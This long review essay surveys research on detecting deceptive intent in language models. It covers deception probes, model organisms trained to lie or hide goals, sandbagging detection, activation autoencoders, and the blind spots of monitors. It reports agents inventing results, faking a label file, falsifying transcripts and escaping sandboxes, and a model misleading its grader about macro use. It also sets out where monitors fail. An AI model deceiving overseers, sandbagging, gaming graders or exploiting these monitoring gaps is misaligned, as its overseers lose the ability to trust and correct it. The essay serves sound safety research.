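A developer can also repeat a model's run exactly, given the same prompt, random choices, tool results and numerical settings, which no one can do with a person. Wolff and colleagues had to compare trials with and without a flash, and the participant's attention and background activity differed from trial to trial, so Barbosa and colleagues could argue that the flash had only reduced this variation. In a model, a researcher can run the same trial twice, change one activation in the second run, and attribute every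 later difference to that change.

Compensation is also easier to study in a model. The monkeys adapted to the loss of LIP over several sessions, but a model with fixed weights does not learn between tests. Later components may still compensate within the same run, and a researcher can look for this by recording which of them respond differently after the ablation.

Tests can be weak even with exact repetition, because prompts still differ from one another and a probe has to separate the intention from everything else that varies between them. In the 2015 pinging data, doubling the number of trials made an apparently lost memory decodable throughout the delay. Too little training data may also explain some of the failed readings in Nadaf's study. Collecting more examples is far easier with a model than with human volunteers.

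## What counts as an intention, and what probes for deception detect

More examples improve a probe only if their labels are right, and an intention is harder to label than a language or an animal. For the misreporting assistant, "intent" could refer to four different things:

| Kind of intent | In the misreporting assistant |
|---|---|
| A belief that a statement is false | It has registered that the accuracy was 71 percent, not 84 |
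| A plan for later text | It is going to write 84 in the results paragraph |
| A goal behind the plan | It is trying to please the client |
| A disposition | It inflates results whenever this client is involved |

An assistant can have one of these without the others. If it writes a story about a dishonest analyst, it may put 84 in the analyst's report knowing the figure is false, but without aiming to mislead anyone. If it has misread the log, it may plan to write 84 and believe the figure is correct. A probe trained on one kind of intent may therefore miss the others.

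### When a state counts as a plan

In his influential book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman describes an intention as a fairly stable state that guides further reasoning as well as the final action. Someone may want to go to the cinema tonight and also want to stay in, but once she intends to go, she stops weighing the options unless something changes. She also works out how to get there and turns down a dinner at the same hour.

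Because the account describes what an intention does, researchers can look for a state with the same role in a model. Suppose they copy the state for "report 84" from a dishonest run into an honest one. If the state is a plan, the assistant should write 84 even several sentences later, adjust the error bars to fit, and leave out a remark that the system missed its target. If the copied state changes only the next word, it affects the output too briefly to be a plan. The rhyme experiment with the Jacobian lens partly met this standard, since changing the planned rhyme also changed the word before it.

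A goal needs a different test, because a model should change its plan when the plan no longer serves its goal. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, gives the example of a model that may have traded on insider information. Falsely denying a trade protects the profit, while falsely admitting to one gains nothing. If the model favors the false denial but not the false admission, the advantage of misleading someone probably contributes to its choice. Shkolnikov adds that the goal may still have come from the prompt or from training. Its origin matters for claims about the model's agency, but a company that wants to stop a false report doesn't need to know it.

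### Choices the model has not made yet

A probe cannot detect a choice the model has not made. In another of Shkolnikov's examples, a user asks a model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". Several questions later, the user asks for the number and the model answers "7". If the model always picks its most likely token before the answer and samples only the answer at random, every repetition of the game reaches the answer in the same state. The answers can still differ, so no game had its own secret number before the model answered.

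The same limit applies to the assistant. Two runs from the same prompt have the same activations before the first word of the report. If one run ends in 84 and the other in 71, random sampling caused the difference, so a probe on those activations can at best show how likely a false report is.

This limits how high the probe can score. Suppose half of the prompts lead to a false report 70 percent of the time and the other half 30 percent of the time. A probe that sorts the prompts perfectly would rank a false report above an honest one in 49 percent of pairs and tie in 42 percent. Ties count as half, so its AUROC would be 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70, even though it misses no information in the activations.

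### Decisions and plans

When the prompt largely settles a decision, a probe can often predict it early. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict whether two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, would call an outside tool to answer a request. The probes used the activation just before the first word of reasoning. With each model tested on two benchmarks, the AUROC was above 0.90 in all four cases and above 0.95 in three. The AUROC dropped early in the reasoning and returned almost to 1 by the end.

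The probe may be detecting the reasons for a decision instead of the decision itself. Each prompt lists the available tools, and a model will usually call one if it fits the request. A probe that detects that a suitable tool is available would predict the model's behavior well even if the model had not decided anything.

Steering provides some evidence of a causal role. Esakkiraja and colleagues steered the models toward or away from a tool call, using the difference between the average activations before the two decisions. At the highest strengths, this reversed 11 to 79 percent of decisions, while a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool could set the volume. The steered model reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. It looked for a way to carry out a choice the researchers had imposed, much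 as Bratman's account would predict. But the researchers kept steering while the model wrote its reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show that the state before the first word was enough to reverse the decision.

A probe that seems to detect a model's decision may also be detecting only the next word. When a model compares several candidates, its activations must carry a candidate's name just before it writes that name, whether or not it will choose that candidate. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) separated the two possibilities by giving models logic puzzles and training two probes at the position just before a model first named a wrong candidate, when it had not yet named the right one. They trained one probe to predict the next candidate mentioned and the other to predict the final answer.

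| Model | Next mention (chance) | Final answer (chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) |

The probe could read the final answer only when the model was about to write it. In Qwen3.5-4B, the probe's accuracy was 18 percent sixteen tokens before the answer appeared in the conclusion, 39 percent four tokens before and 86 percent one token before. To check that the probe was sensitive enough, Han and colleagues added a weak artificial signal for the answer to the activations. At a tenth of full strength, the signal raised accuracy to 32 percent. The probe would therefore have detected a signal of that strength along the same direction, but it might have missed one in another form.

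The result reversed when Qwen3-8B reasoned through multiple-choice questions. Probe accuracy was 63 percentage points above the baseline for the final answer, but only 23 points above it for the next option mentioned. Probes could also detect the answer before the model had mentioned any option. This experiment differed from the first in its model, task, positions and type of probe, so the cause of the reversal is unknown.

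Han and colleagues also tried to test what the activations cause, but their main test failed. They steered the model toward a different answer at the point where it writes its answer, where an effect should have been easiest to get. This changed none of 400 answers, so they drew no conclusion from steering. In a follow-up, they replaced the whole activation before one candidate's name with the activation from before another's. This changed the next name in 70 percent of cases, compared with 9 percent when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5 percent of cases, compared with 0.3 percent without any intervention. These results are what one would expect if the activation prepares the model to write the next word rather than encoding a plan.

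If a probe detects "84" in the misreporting assistant, the assistant might only be about to write "A result of 84 would have met the target."

Plans to deceive may develop over many steps. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, gave Qwen3-14B tasks it could not complete, for example because a tool was broken or a file did not exist. The agent sometimes reported the problem and sometimes invented a result. For each run, they found the first step that revealed which the agent would do and used only activations from earlier steps. Their detector averages these activations and checks whether the average is more similar to past honest runs or past deceptive ones.

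The detector reached an AUROC of 0.894 with all the earlier steps and 0.904 without the last seven. Only runs with at least eight earlier steps remain after that cut, so the two figures may cover different runs. The average AUROC was 0.51 after the first step of the task and 0.80 after the tenth, so the agent doesn't seem to begin with a readable plan to deceive. The signal could reflect a growing intention or the agent's situation, since an agent that has failed five times may be more likely to invent a result. A classifier given only the text of the same steps would help separate these explanations.

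When their detector flagged a run, Li and colleagues then steered it toward honesty. Of the 216 flagged runs that would have been deceptive, 121 became honest. But 13 of the 48 that would have been honest became deceptive, so the intervention did more than remove an intention to deceive. Steering with a random direction of the same size would show how much of the improvement came simply from disturbing the agent.

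### The labeling problem

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their labels describe behavior, not intent. Labeling intent requires knowing what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples where they can be confident of either. They focus on *strategic deception*, a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They identify three ways an apparent example can mislead.

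First, the behavior may be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door to get into the garden may have learned that whining works, without any idea of what its owner will believe. Smith and colleagues describe a similar case in which one copy of a model summarized loan applications and a second copy made the decisions. Training rewarded the pair for favoring some nationalities and penalized summaries that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavored applicants more critically. It may have planned to get around the penalty, or it may just have learned to write harsher summaries for certain people, and the summaries could be the same either way. To find out which happened, researchers would have to change what the model believes about its reader and see whether its behavior changes.

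Second, researchers often induce deception by giving a model a fictional role, and the model may treat the role as an instruction to write in character. Third, the prompt may change what the model believes. If a system message tells the assistant that the log contains an error and the corrected figure is 84, the assistant may report 84 in good faith, but a researcher who compares the report with the log would label the report a lie.

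One response is to label only what an outsider can check. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent's reports with a record of what it saw and did. In one task, an agent had to return a cabinet and forward the return label to a friend, but the attachment was unreadable. The agent wrote its own text file, gave it the original filename and told the user it had sent the printable label. Zhang and colleagues label false claims, omissions and evasive wording separately, and train a probe for each.

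These labels are clear, but the probes cannot detect the agents' intentions directly because Zhang and colleagues get the activations by running the transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash. These activations show how GLM-4.7-Flash processes the text, not what the original agent computed, so the probes can detect an intention only from evidence in the transcript.

A stricter approach is to train models whose beliefs researchers can check. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. They examined seven families of existing *model organisms*, models deliberately trained to misbehave, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They then trained 13 of their own. One acts on the belief that the user is female, using the feminine form when it translates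 "I went to the bakery" into French. When asked directly about the user's gender, it writes in its private reasoning that it knows the user is female, then tells the user that it has no such information.

This method works only for lies that can be read somewhere, here in the chain of thought. Cooney and colleagues point out that this is circular, because proving that a model holds a belief contrary to what it says is itself a kind of lie detection. Models whose beliefs no existing method can read therefore can't become test cases, even though they would matter most for monitoring.

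### From one pair of instructions to 163,000 transcripts

Much of the current work on deception probes starts from a design that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. They instructed a model to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one, and followed both instructions with the same factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth". They then trained a linear probe to identify from the activations which instruction the model had received. They left out the last five tokens so that the probe could not rely on whether the statement was true.

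The probe reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on new examples of strategic deception, such as concealing insider trading. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported that it caught at least 96 percent of deceptive responses with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, found an error in how the released code set the threshold, and got 73.2 percent after correcting it.

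The training label for this probe is the instruction, not a lie. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gives a formula for how often the two coincide. Take questions on which the deceptive instruction calls for a lie, and ask each one under both instructions. If the model lies at rate $d_h$ under the honest instruction and $d_d$ under the deceptive one, the labels agree on a share

$$\gamma = \tfrac12\big[(1-d_h) + d_d\big]$$

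of the cases. For a model that never lies under the first instruction and lies 89 percent of the time under the second, $\gamma$ is 0.945. For a model that obeys both instructions perfectly, $\gamma$ is 1, and the data cannot show whether the probe detects lying or being told to lie.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested how much the choice of instructions matters. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different instructions, training facts, layers and tokens. The instructions accounted for 70.6 percent of the variation in performance, and none of the other choices for more than 3 percent. They then compared three approaches on ten datasets of deceptive and honest answers:

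| Probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe for all datasets | 0.721 |
| Best probe for each dataset | 0.797 |

The last figure is optimistic because Natarajan and colleagues chose each probe after seeing the results. When they chose the best probe on one half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half in 45 percent of trials. That is far better than the 6 percent expected by chance, but a company would still be considerably uncertain about which probe to use.

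On one dataset, in which models contradict facts they know, the original probe scored 0.374, which is worse than guessing. In a similar scenario, a model speaking for Boeing is told to protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asks it whether Boeing knew about software problems before two crashes. The original probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe treats the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. A probe based on instructions to tell outright lies classified the answer correctly.

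A probe can fail like this even when the activations contain the information it needs. Natarajan and colleagues trained a separate linear probe on part of each of the ten datasets, and nine of these probes scored at least 0.993 on the rest of their dataset. Such probes can use shortcuts specific to their dataset, so they might do badly elsewhere. Still, the activations contained enough information to separate the honest answers from the deceptive ones, and the general probe missed much of it.

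Probes do worse again when lying comes from training instead of a prompt. Cooney and colleagues tested two activation probes and a classifier based on the model's answers to follow-up questions. When prompts told the original models to lie, the median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest answers) was 0.81 to 0.85. On the model organisms, which were trained to lie, it fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. Guessing gives 0.50. Another model that read the chain of thought reached 0.82, partly because Cooney and colleagues had selected organisms whose reasoning revealed the lie.

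More data and larger probes have since improved on this. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a dataset of 163,016 transcripts from 28 kinds of situation. The researchers try to detect *knowing falsehoods*, statements that the model believes to be false, which avoids the question of intent. In the training data, something earlier in the transcript usually contradicts the statement, so the label does not depend on guessing what a particular model believes.

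Their probes use activations from six layers and many tokens. The largest, the *axial* probe, is a small transformer that combines information across layers and tokens. The researchers add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" after the model's answer. They run the model once with "Yes" as its reply and once with "No", and use the difference between the two probe scores, which cancels anything about the conversation that affects both scores equally.

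The first test used agents with a hidden instruction to sabotage a task. The best probe detected the harmful steps with an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. The difference was larger at a strict threshold with 1 percent false alarms, where one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps by Qwen3.5-397B than a text monitor did. The text monitor had no access to the agent's system prompt, whereas activations can carry information from it. But a probe that detected only the hidden instruction would also have flagged harmless steps from the same runs, which counted as negative examples.

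The second test is closer to the misreporting assistant, because nothing in the transcript shows whether the model is lying. Two model organisms deny having the same hidden goal in the same words, but only one of them has it. Hollinsworth and colleagues used eight organisms, seven from Cooney and colleagues and one of their own, and left out the chain of thought. The axial probe reached AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of them. It scored 0.81 and 0.83 on the two that conceal what they believe about the user's gender, and 0.63 on one that deliberately does badly at mathematics.

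These results are much better than those of Cooney and colleagues, though easier examples may explain part of the difference. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only the lies that a monitor reading the chain of thought had flagged and the honest denials that it had not flagged.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested a simpler method, which compares the model's output scores for admitting and for denying a falsehood after the follow-up question, regardless of which word the model would choose. It did about as well as the axial probe, with a median AUROC over the eight organisms of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. The lies were therefore detectable at the output once someone asked the right question, so these experiments do not show a state that only a probe can read.

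Knowing falsehoods are also only part of deception, since a model can mislead with true statements. Haralambiev (2026) argues in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* that a model that treats its harmful behavior as justified may have no conflict for a deception probe to detect.

### Dispositions before the trigger

The earlier toy model can show why a disposition may stay out of the activations until something triggers it. Let $c$ be 1 if the prompt names a certain client and 0 otherwise, and let $r$ be 1 if the result is disappointing and 0 otherwise. One unit in the assistant computes

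$$u = \mathrm{ReLU}(c + r - 1),$$

which is 1 when both conditions hold and 0 in every other case. A later layer adds $2u$ to $x$. As before, $x$ starts at $-0.5$ and the assistant reports 84 if the final $x$ is positive. It therefore inflates disappointing results for this client and no one else.

A second assistant differs from the first in only one weight, so that its later layer adds $0u$ and it never lies. On every prompt that doesn't name the client, $u$ is 0 and the two assistants compute exactly the same numbers at every layer, so no method that reads only those activations can tell them apart.

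Training rarely changes a real model as neatly as in the toy case. In the Jacobian-lens audits, signs of trained misbehavior appeared even on harmless requests. But Hollinsworth and colleagues built a model organism that comes close. When enterprise customers ask about computer hardware, it steers them toward Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider, and denies doing so. Training kept its behavior with free-tier customers close to the original model's.

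When enterprise customers asked about the hidden goal, the axial probe caught 94 percent of the false denials, with a false-alarm rate of 2 percent. It flagged only 2 percent of the same denials when free customers asked, no more than its false-alarm rate. The AUROC for free customers was 0.75, so some trace of the goal may have remained, but too little for a useful alarm. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal when it is in its free-tier role. If so, the denial is not a lie and the probe should not flag it, but an auditor who tested only the free tier would still get the wrong impression of the model.

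A similar explanation may apply to the model organism that does badly at mathematics. When Hollinsworth and colleagues included an example of the behavior in the conversation, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. The example may have activated the model's knowledge of its own disposition. The example also put evidence against the denial into the text, which makes the falsehood easier to detect by other means.

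### A truth probe that scored below chance

A deception probe that does much worse than guessing might suggest that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it. Jayabahu tested this explanation in a game simple enough to check every step. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite.

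| User | Secret bit | Answer the game calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies, where the model is honest. The secret bit and the required answer are then always the same, so training cannot determine which of them the probe will follow. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*. With rivals, the two are always opposite. If the probe ranks a rival case with bit 1 above one with bit 0, that counts as correct for the bit and as wrong for the required answer. Counting ties as half, this gives

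$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{answer}} = 1 - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}.$$

A probe that follows the required answer perfectly will therefore score 0 as a truth probe, whether or not the truth is still in the activations.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. To keep the probe from detecting the next token, each prompt assigned two new letters to the values 0 and 1, and the model answered with a letter. At the last layer, a probe trained only on allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rivals over three training runs. A probe trained on both allies and rivals, with the secret bit as its label, reached 1.000 in all three runs on the same activations. The truth was therefore linearly decodable throughout, and the first probe failed because of the examples used to train it.

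The second probe could not have succeeded by combining the required answer with the type of user. If we write the bit and the answer as $+1$ or $-1$, and the user as $+1$ for an ally and $-1$ for a rival, then the bit is the product of the answer and the user. A linear probe cannot compute such a product, as the earlier sponsor case showed, so the activations must have carried the bit in a more direct form.

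A second experiment shows that even a perfect score on honest cases does not establish that a probe detects truth. Jayabahu instructed Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals, using 15 different wordings. For one wording, two probes classified every ally case correctly. The first was trained on ally conversations from that wording, and the second on ally conversations from another. On the rival cases for the same wording, the first probe scored 0.080 and the second 0.986. A researcher with only the first probe might have concluded that this wording made the model hide the truth.

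The main result has two limitations. The probe trained on both groups had about twice as many examples, so the benefit may not come entirely from including rivals. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may be reading a copy of the bit from the prompt instead of anything the model computed. In another version, the model had to infer the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. A probe trained on both groups was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in deeper layers, which copying from the prompt would not explain. But no model learned to lie reliably in that version.

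A probe could read the truth direction, but steering along it had little effect on the model's answers. Jayabahu steered an instructed version of Gemma-2-9B that told rivals the truth about 20 percent of the time. Small doses along the direction of the probe trained on both allies and rivals kept the rate between 21.4 and 22.6 percent, with no consistent trend over an eightfold range of doses. At larger doses the rate rose to 26.4 percent, then fell again. The direction of the probe trained only on allies had a much stronger effect. Among rival cases where the bit was 1, steering along it moved the share of truthful answers from 16 to 93 percent. The direction of the probe trained on both groups, which was the better truth probe, moved that share only between 37 and 52 percent. The sparse-autoencoder study of a truth probe found a similar gap between the features that move the probe's score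 and those that move the answer.

The model has to use the bit in some form to give a rival the wrong bit, so these results do not show that it ignores the truth. Removing the direction at layer 32 did not change the model's behavior, but it also did not erase the bit, which a newly trained probe could still recover perfectly. Replacing the whole activation reversed the answers. The model may use the bit earlier, or along directions that neither probe found.

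To avoid aliasing, a researcher needs examples in which the model lies and someone knows the truth. The company with the misreporting assistant may have only reports it has checked and found honest. A probe trained on those reports could be right every time and still be measuring which figure the assistant is about to give.

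## Whether a monitor would miss an intention it cannot read at the output

Better training examples can repair many failures of deception probes. An intention that drives a model while its own output layer shows nothing could be harder to deal with. Nadaf sees direct implications for safety monitoring in the function-vector results, and the same worry applies to intentions that a model forms by itself. The argument that monitors have a blind spot has three premises and a conclusion:

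1. Some internal states drive a model's behavior before the output layer can read them.
2. Monitors rely on output-aligned readers.
3. A misaligned intention can be such a state.
4. Therefore, monitors miss some misaligned intentions.

### Do the premises hold?

The first premise is true, though function vectors are weak evidence for it because Nadaf applied the lens to runs without the vector. States that models produce on their own are better evidence. When Qwen relies on a passage, it uses directions that the unembedding barely registers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 breaks lines at the right width, though even a lens corrected for depth shows no character count. In most of these cases another method recovered the information, which weakens the argument but doesn't make the premise false.

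The second premise is mostly false for monitors that read activations, because developers and researchers usually build them from trained probes, which need not be output-aligned. A defender of the argument could reply that the typical monitor AISI describes reads an agent's actions and reasoning text, not its activations. OpenAI mentions activations as a possible basis for monitoring, but it too has so far relied on the chain of thought.

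A security incident in July 2026 illustrates this reply. AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, notes that the outside investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts and that, as far as the published reports show, nobody read the model's activations. The agents had looked for ways to falsify their transcripts, and the investigators found small falsified passages in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. But OpenAI said that its usual chain-of-thought monitor, which was not running, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, so the incident is a case of missing monitoring rather than an unreadable intention.

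The argument becomes stronger if the second premise is about monitors that read text. 凤凰网科技 reports that in its December 2026 tests of such a monitor, AISI asked models to escape a simulated sandbox while the monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped without triggering an alarm in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. A monitor that also read the models' reasoning text might catch more, but OpenAI found that agents write noticeably less of it when they know a monitor is watching.

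The third premise is only that a misaligned intention *can* be unreadable at the output. A trained model that exploited supposed biases in its scoring systems supports this, because "reward" and "bias" appeared in the Jacobian lens but not in the logit lens. One objection is that a plan that shapes many later steps has to be available to many parts of the model, so by Nanda's reasoning it should have a consistent direction that a good reader can find. The objection is weaker for a practiced habit, which might need only one narrow circuit. None of the audits or probe studies has yet found a misaligned intention that demonstrably drives behavior and that every well-trained reader misses.

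These three premises are also not enough to establish the conclusion, because a monitor that cannot read an intention at first may still be able to read it before the intention causes any harm.

### Late in the network and late in the text

An intention can become readable late in two senses. It may be readable only in the last layers while the model computes a single token, or only many tokens after the model formed it.

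Suppose a model with 32 layers takes 32 milliseconds to compute a token, one millisecond per layer, and the logit lens can read the intention only at layer 28. The monitor then gets the reading four milliseconds before the model chooses the token. The gap of 20 or more layers that Nadaf highlights between steering and reading would last only about 20 milliseconds. The monitor can usually still act after the model chooses the token. An agent's command takes effect only when the agent has written all of it and the surrounding software runs it, and a company can hold a report until a check is complete. A monitor that can stop the next action therefore loses little by reading at layer 28 instead of layer 6.

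A delay of many tokens does more harm. Suppose the misreporting assistant decides at step 10 of a long task to inflate the result, and the monitor first detects the decision at step 180, when the assistant types 84. The company can still stop the report, but by then the assistant may have deleted the original log and sent the sponsor an encouraging message, neither of which looked suspicious by itself.

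| When the monitor can first read the intention | What the company loses |
|---|---|
| In a late layer, before the next action | Almost nothing, if it can stop the action |
| Many steps later, but before the main harm | Control over the earlier steps |
| After the harm | Everything except the chance to investigate |
| Never in the form it monitors | Even the knowledge that something went wrong |

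The case in the last row can occur even when the state is readable. If the assistant misleads with true statements, for example, a probe for falsehoods isn't trained to detect that, though a probe trained on a different label might detect it easily.

### How a test can hide the misses

The overall share of cases that a monitor catches, its *recall*, depends on how many cases it can read. If $u$ is the share of cases that are unreadable to it, then

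$$R = (1-u)\,R_{\text{readable}} + u\,R_{\text{unreadable}}.$$

Suppose the monitor catches 95 percent of readable cases and none of the others, and 30 percent of cases are unreadable to it. Its recall is

$$0.70 \times 0.95 + 0.30 \times 0 = 0.665,$$

or 66.5 percent. If its test set contains only readable cases, the test will report 95 percent. Out of 1,000 false reports, the company would expect to miss 50 and would actually miss 335.

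A company could accidentally build a test set that contains only cases the model put into words. This would happen if it found past false reports by searching for reasoning text that admits to inflating a result. A probe tested on those cases may do much worse on the false reports that the search missed.

By the same calculation, catching every readable case would raise overall recall only to 70 percent. Adding a second monitor that caught half of the unreadable cases would raise it to 81.5 percent, even if that monitor added nothing on the readable ones. But the second monitor must miss different cases from the first, and two probes trained on the same examples may well miss the same ones.

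The 30 percent is only an illustration. To measure the real share, a company would have to find false reports without using the monitor, for example by rerunning randomly chosen experiments. If one report in 10,000 is false, it would have to check about a million reports to find 100 false ones. When misbehavior is this rare, developers have to test monitors on cases they have created themselves.

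### Reading more layers and positions

The most direct remedy is to read the model at more layers and positions. Okamoto and Sarti's probe worked best in early layers and failed in later ones, and an assistant may store information at one position long before using it. A monitor that reads only one layer or position can therefore miss information that is easy to find elsewhere.

More readings also produce more false alarms. A run of 300 tokens through 32 layers gives 9,600 places to read. If each reading has a 1-in-10,000 chance of a false alarm and the readings are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in an honest run is

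$$1 - 0.9999^{9600} \approx 0.62.$$

Neighboring readings are usually similar, so the real figure would be lower, but a company still could not respond to every alarm. It is better to train one probe that combines the readings into a single score. The many-layer deception probes do this, but even the largest did poorly on the model that deliberately does badly at mathematics, so combining more readings does not work in every case.

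### Putting activations into words

A probe can find only what someone has labeled. A natural-language autoencoder needs no such labels. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the *verbalizer*, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description $z$ of it. The second, the *reconstructor*, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average error

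$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_\ell - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2,$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the rebuilt activation. A description that leaves out something important should make the activation harder to rebuild. To keep the text readable, the researchers first train both copies on ordinary summaries.

They measure success by the fraction of variance that the reconstruction explains, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8, so an intention could be in the 20 to 40 percent of the variance left unexplained. The J-space shows that a small share of the variance can have a large influence, so a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the description includes what matters most.

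In a finding that resembles the case of the misreporting assistant, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was told to complete a task without macros. It used a macro anyway and added a variable declaring that it had not. The autoencoder's descriptions indicated that the model was thinking about a grader and regarded the variable as a way to mislead it, though the model wrote none of this reasoning down.

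The autoencoder also detected unspoken suspicions of being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied it to 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any resulting description mentioned an evaluation. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5 percent of transcripts met this standard, and on seven of those 10, Claude Opus 4.6 never expressed the suspicion in writing. In a control set of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, the method flagged two, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

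The most demanding test used the model that exploits supposed biases in its scoring systems, so the researchers knew what an auditor should find. AI auditors with the autoencoder could identify this hidden aim without access to the model's training data. The technology site Noqta reports that they succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of audits, compared with under 3 percent for other methods, which means at least 85 percent still failed.

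The verbalizer in this test started as a copy of the misaligned model. It sometimes named the fictional study from which the model had learned about the biases, although that study was not in the autoencoder's training data. This information may have come from the verbalizer's weights instead of the activation it was describing. The difference hardly matters for an audit, because the knowledge is in the model either way, but it is important for a monitor, which has to detect whether the aim is active in a particular run.

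The result also depended on the layer. An autoencoder just before the middle of the model mentioned the general idea of scoring biases. Another, two-thirds of the way through, often mentioned particular biases but not the idea that connects them.

Another case shows how early a warning might come. When Opus 4.6 was continuing a poem whose first line ended in "grab it", the description of its activations at the line break mentioned "rabbit" before the model had written any of the next line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. The rhyme changed about half the time, so the plan they had read influenced the text.

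In the second case, a user asked for a calculation whose correct answer was 491, and the researchers had rigged the calculator tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the answer, not at any earlier token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model noticed the discrepancy as it answered and had not planned to deceive. If so, there was no earlier plan for a monitor to find.

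The descriptions make false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which training did not reduce. General themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at neighboring tokens were more often true. Readers can check claims about the text by reading it, but they have no such check for claims about what the model intends.

Reading 50 tokens can also miss much. In a blackmail test, the autoencoder flagged fewer transcripts than the model's own writing did, and even its descriptions of tokens next to a written suspicion did not reveal that suspicion. Each description can approach 500 tokens, so reading every token of a 1,000-token report could require nearly half a million tokens of description. The method is therefore better suited to audits and investigations than to checking every report.

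### Disturbing the model

Researchers can also look for a hidden intention without reading it, by disturbing the model and checking whether its behavior changes in a revealing way. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, used this idea to detect *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance on a test. They added random numbers to the model's weights. This damage should rarely make an honest model much better, but if a model is holding back, it may disrupt the holding back before it disrupts the ability, and the model's score may rise.

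Tice and colleagues tried about 100 noise levels with five sets of random numbers and computed the *improvement ratio*

$$\phi = \frac{\text{best accuracy with noise}}{\text{accuracy without noise}}.$$

When the models were instructed to do badly, noise improved their scores in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. The average ratios ranged from about 1.2 to 10.3, compared with 1.0 to 1.14 for the same models without such instructions.

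Part of this difference comes from using a ratio. A model that starts at 90 percent can't reach a ratio above 1.11, while one that starts at 9 percent can reach 11. A fairer comparison would include honest models that are weak at the task.

In a more realistic test, Mistral Large was not told to underperform. While looking through files, it found a note warning that developers would not deploy it if it did too well at mathematics. Its accuracy on 30 problems was 66.6 percent, while two noisy versions solved all 30. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because a model with a two-thirds chance of solving each problem would solve all 30 about five times in a million, and even 500 tries would rarely produce a perfect score. But the unaltered model explained in its reasoning text why it was giving wrong answers, so an ordinary text monitor could have caught it. The experiment therefore does not show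 that noise exposes an intention that a text monitor would miss.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a harder test by AISI researchers, in which a red team prepared five models and a blue team tried to find the sandbaggers. Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest, but the red team had given some of them odd habits to cause false alarms. After 160 hours, the blue team had missed one sandbagger and accused all three honest models, so it was right about one of the five models. After another 80 hours, with permission to train the models, it was right about two.

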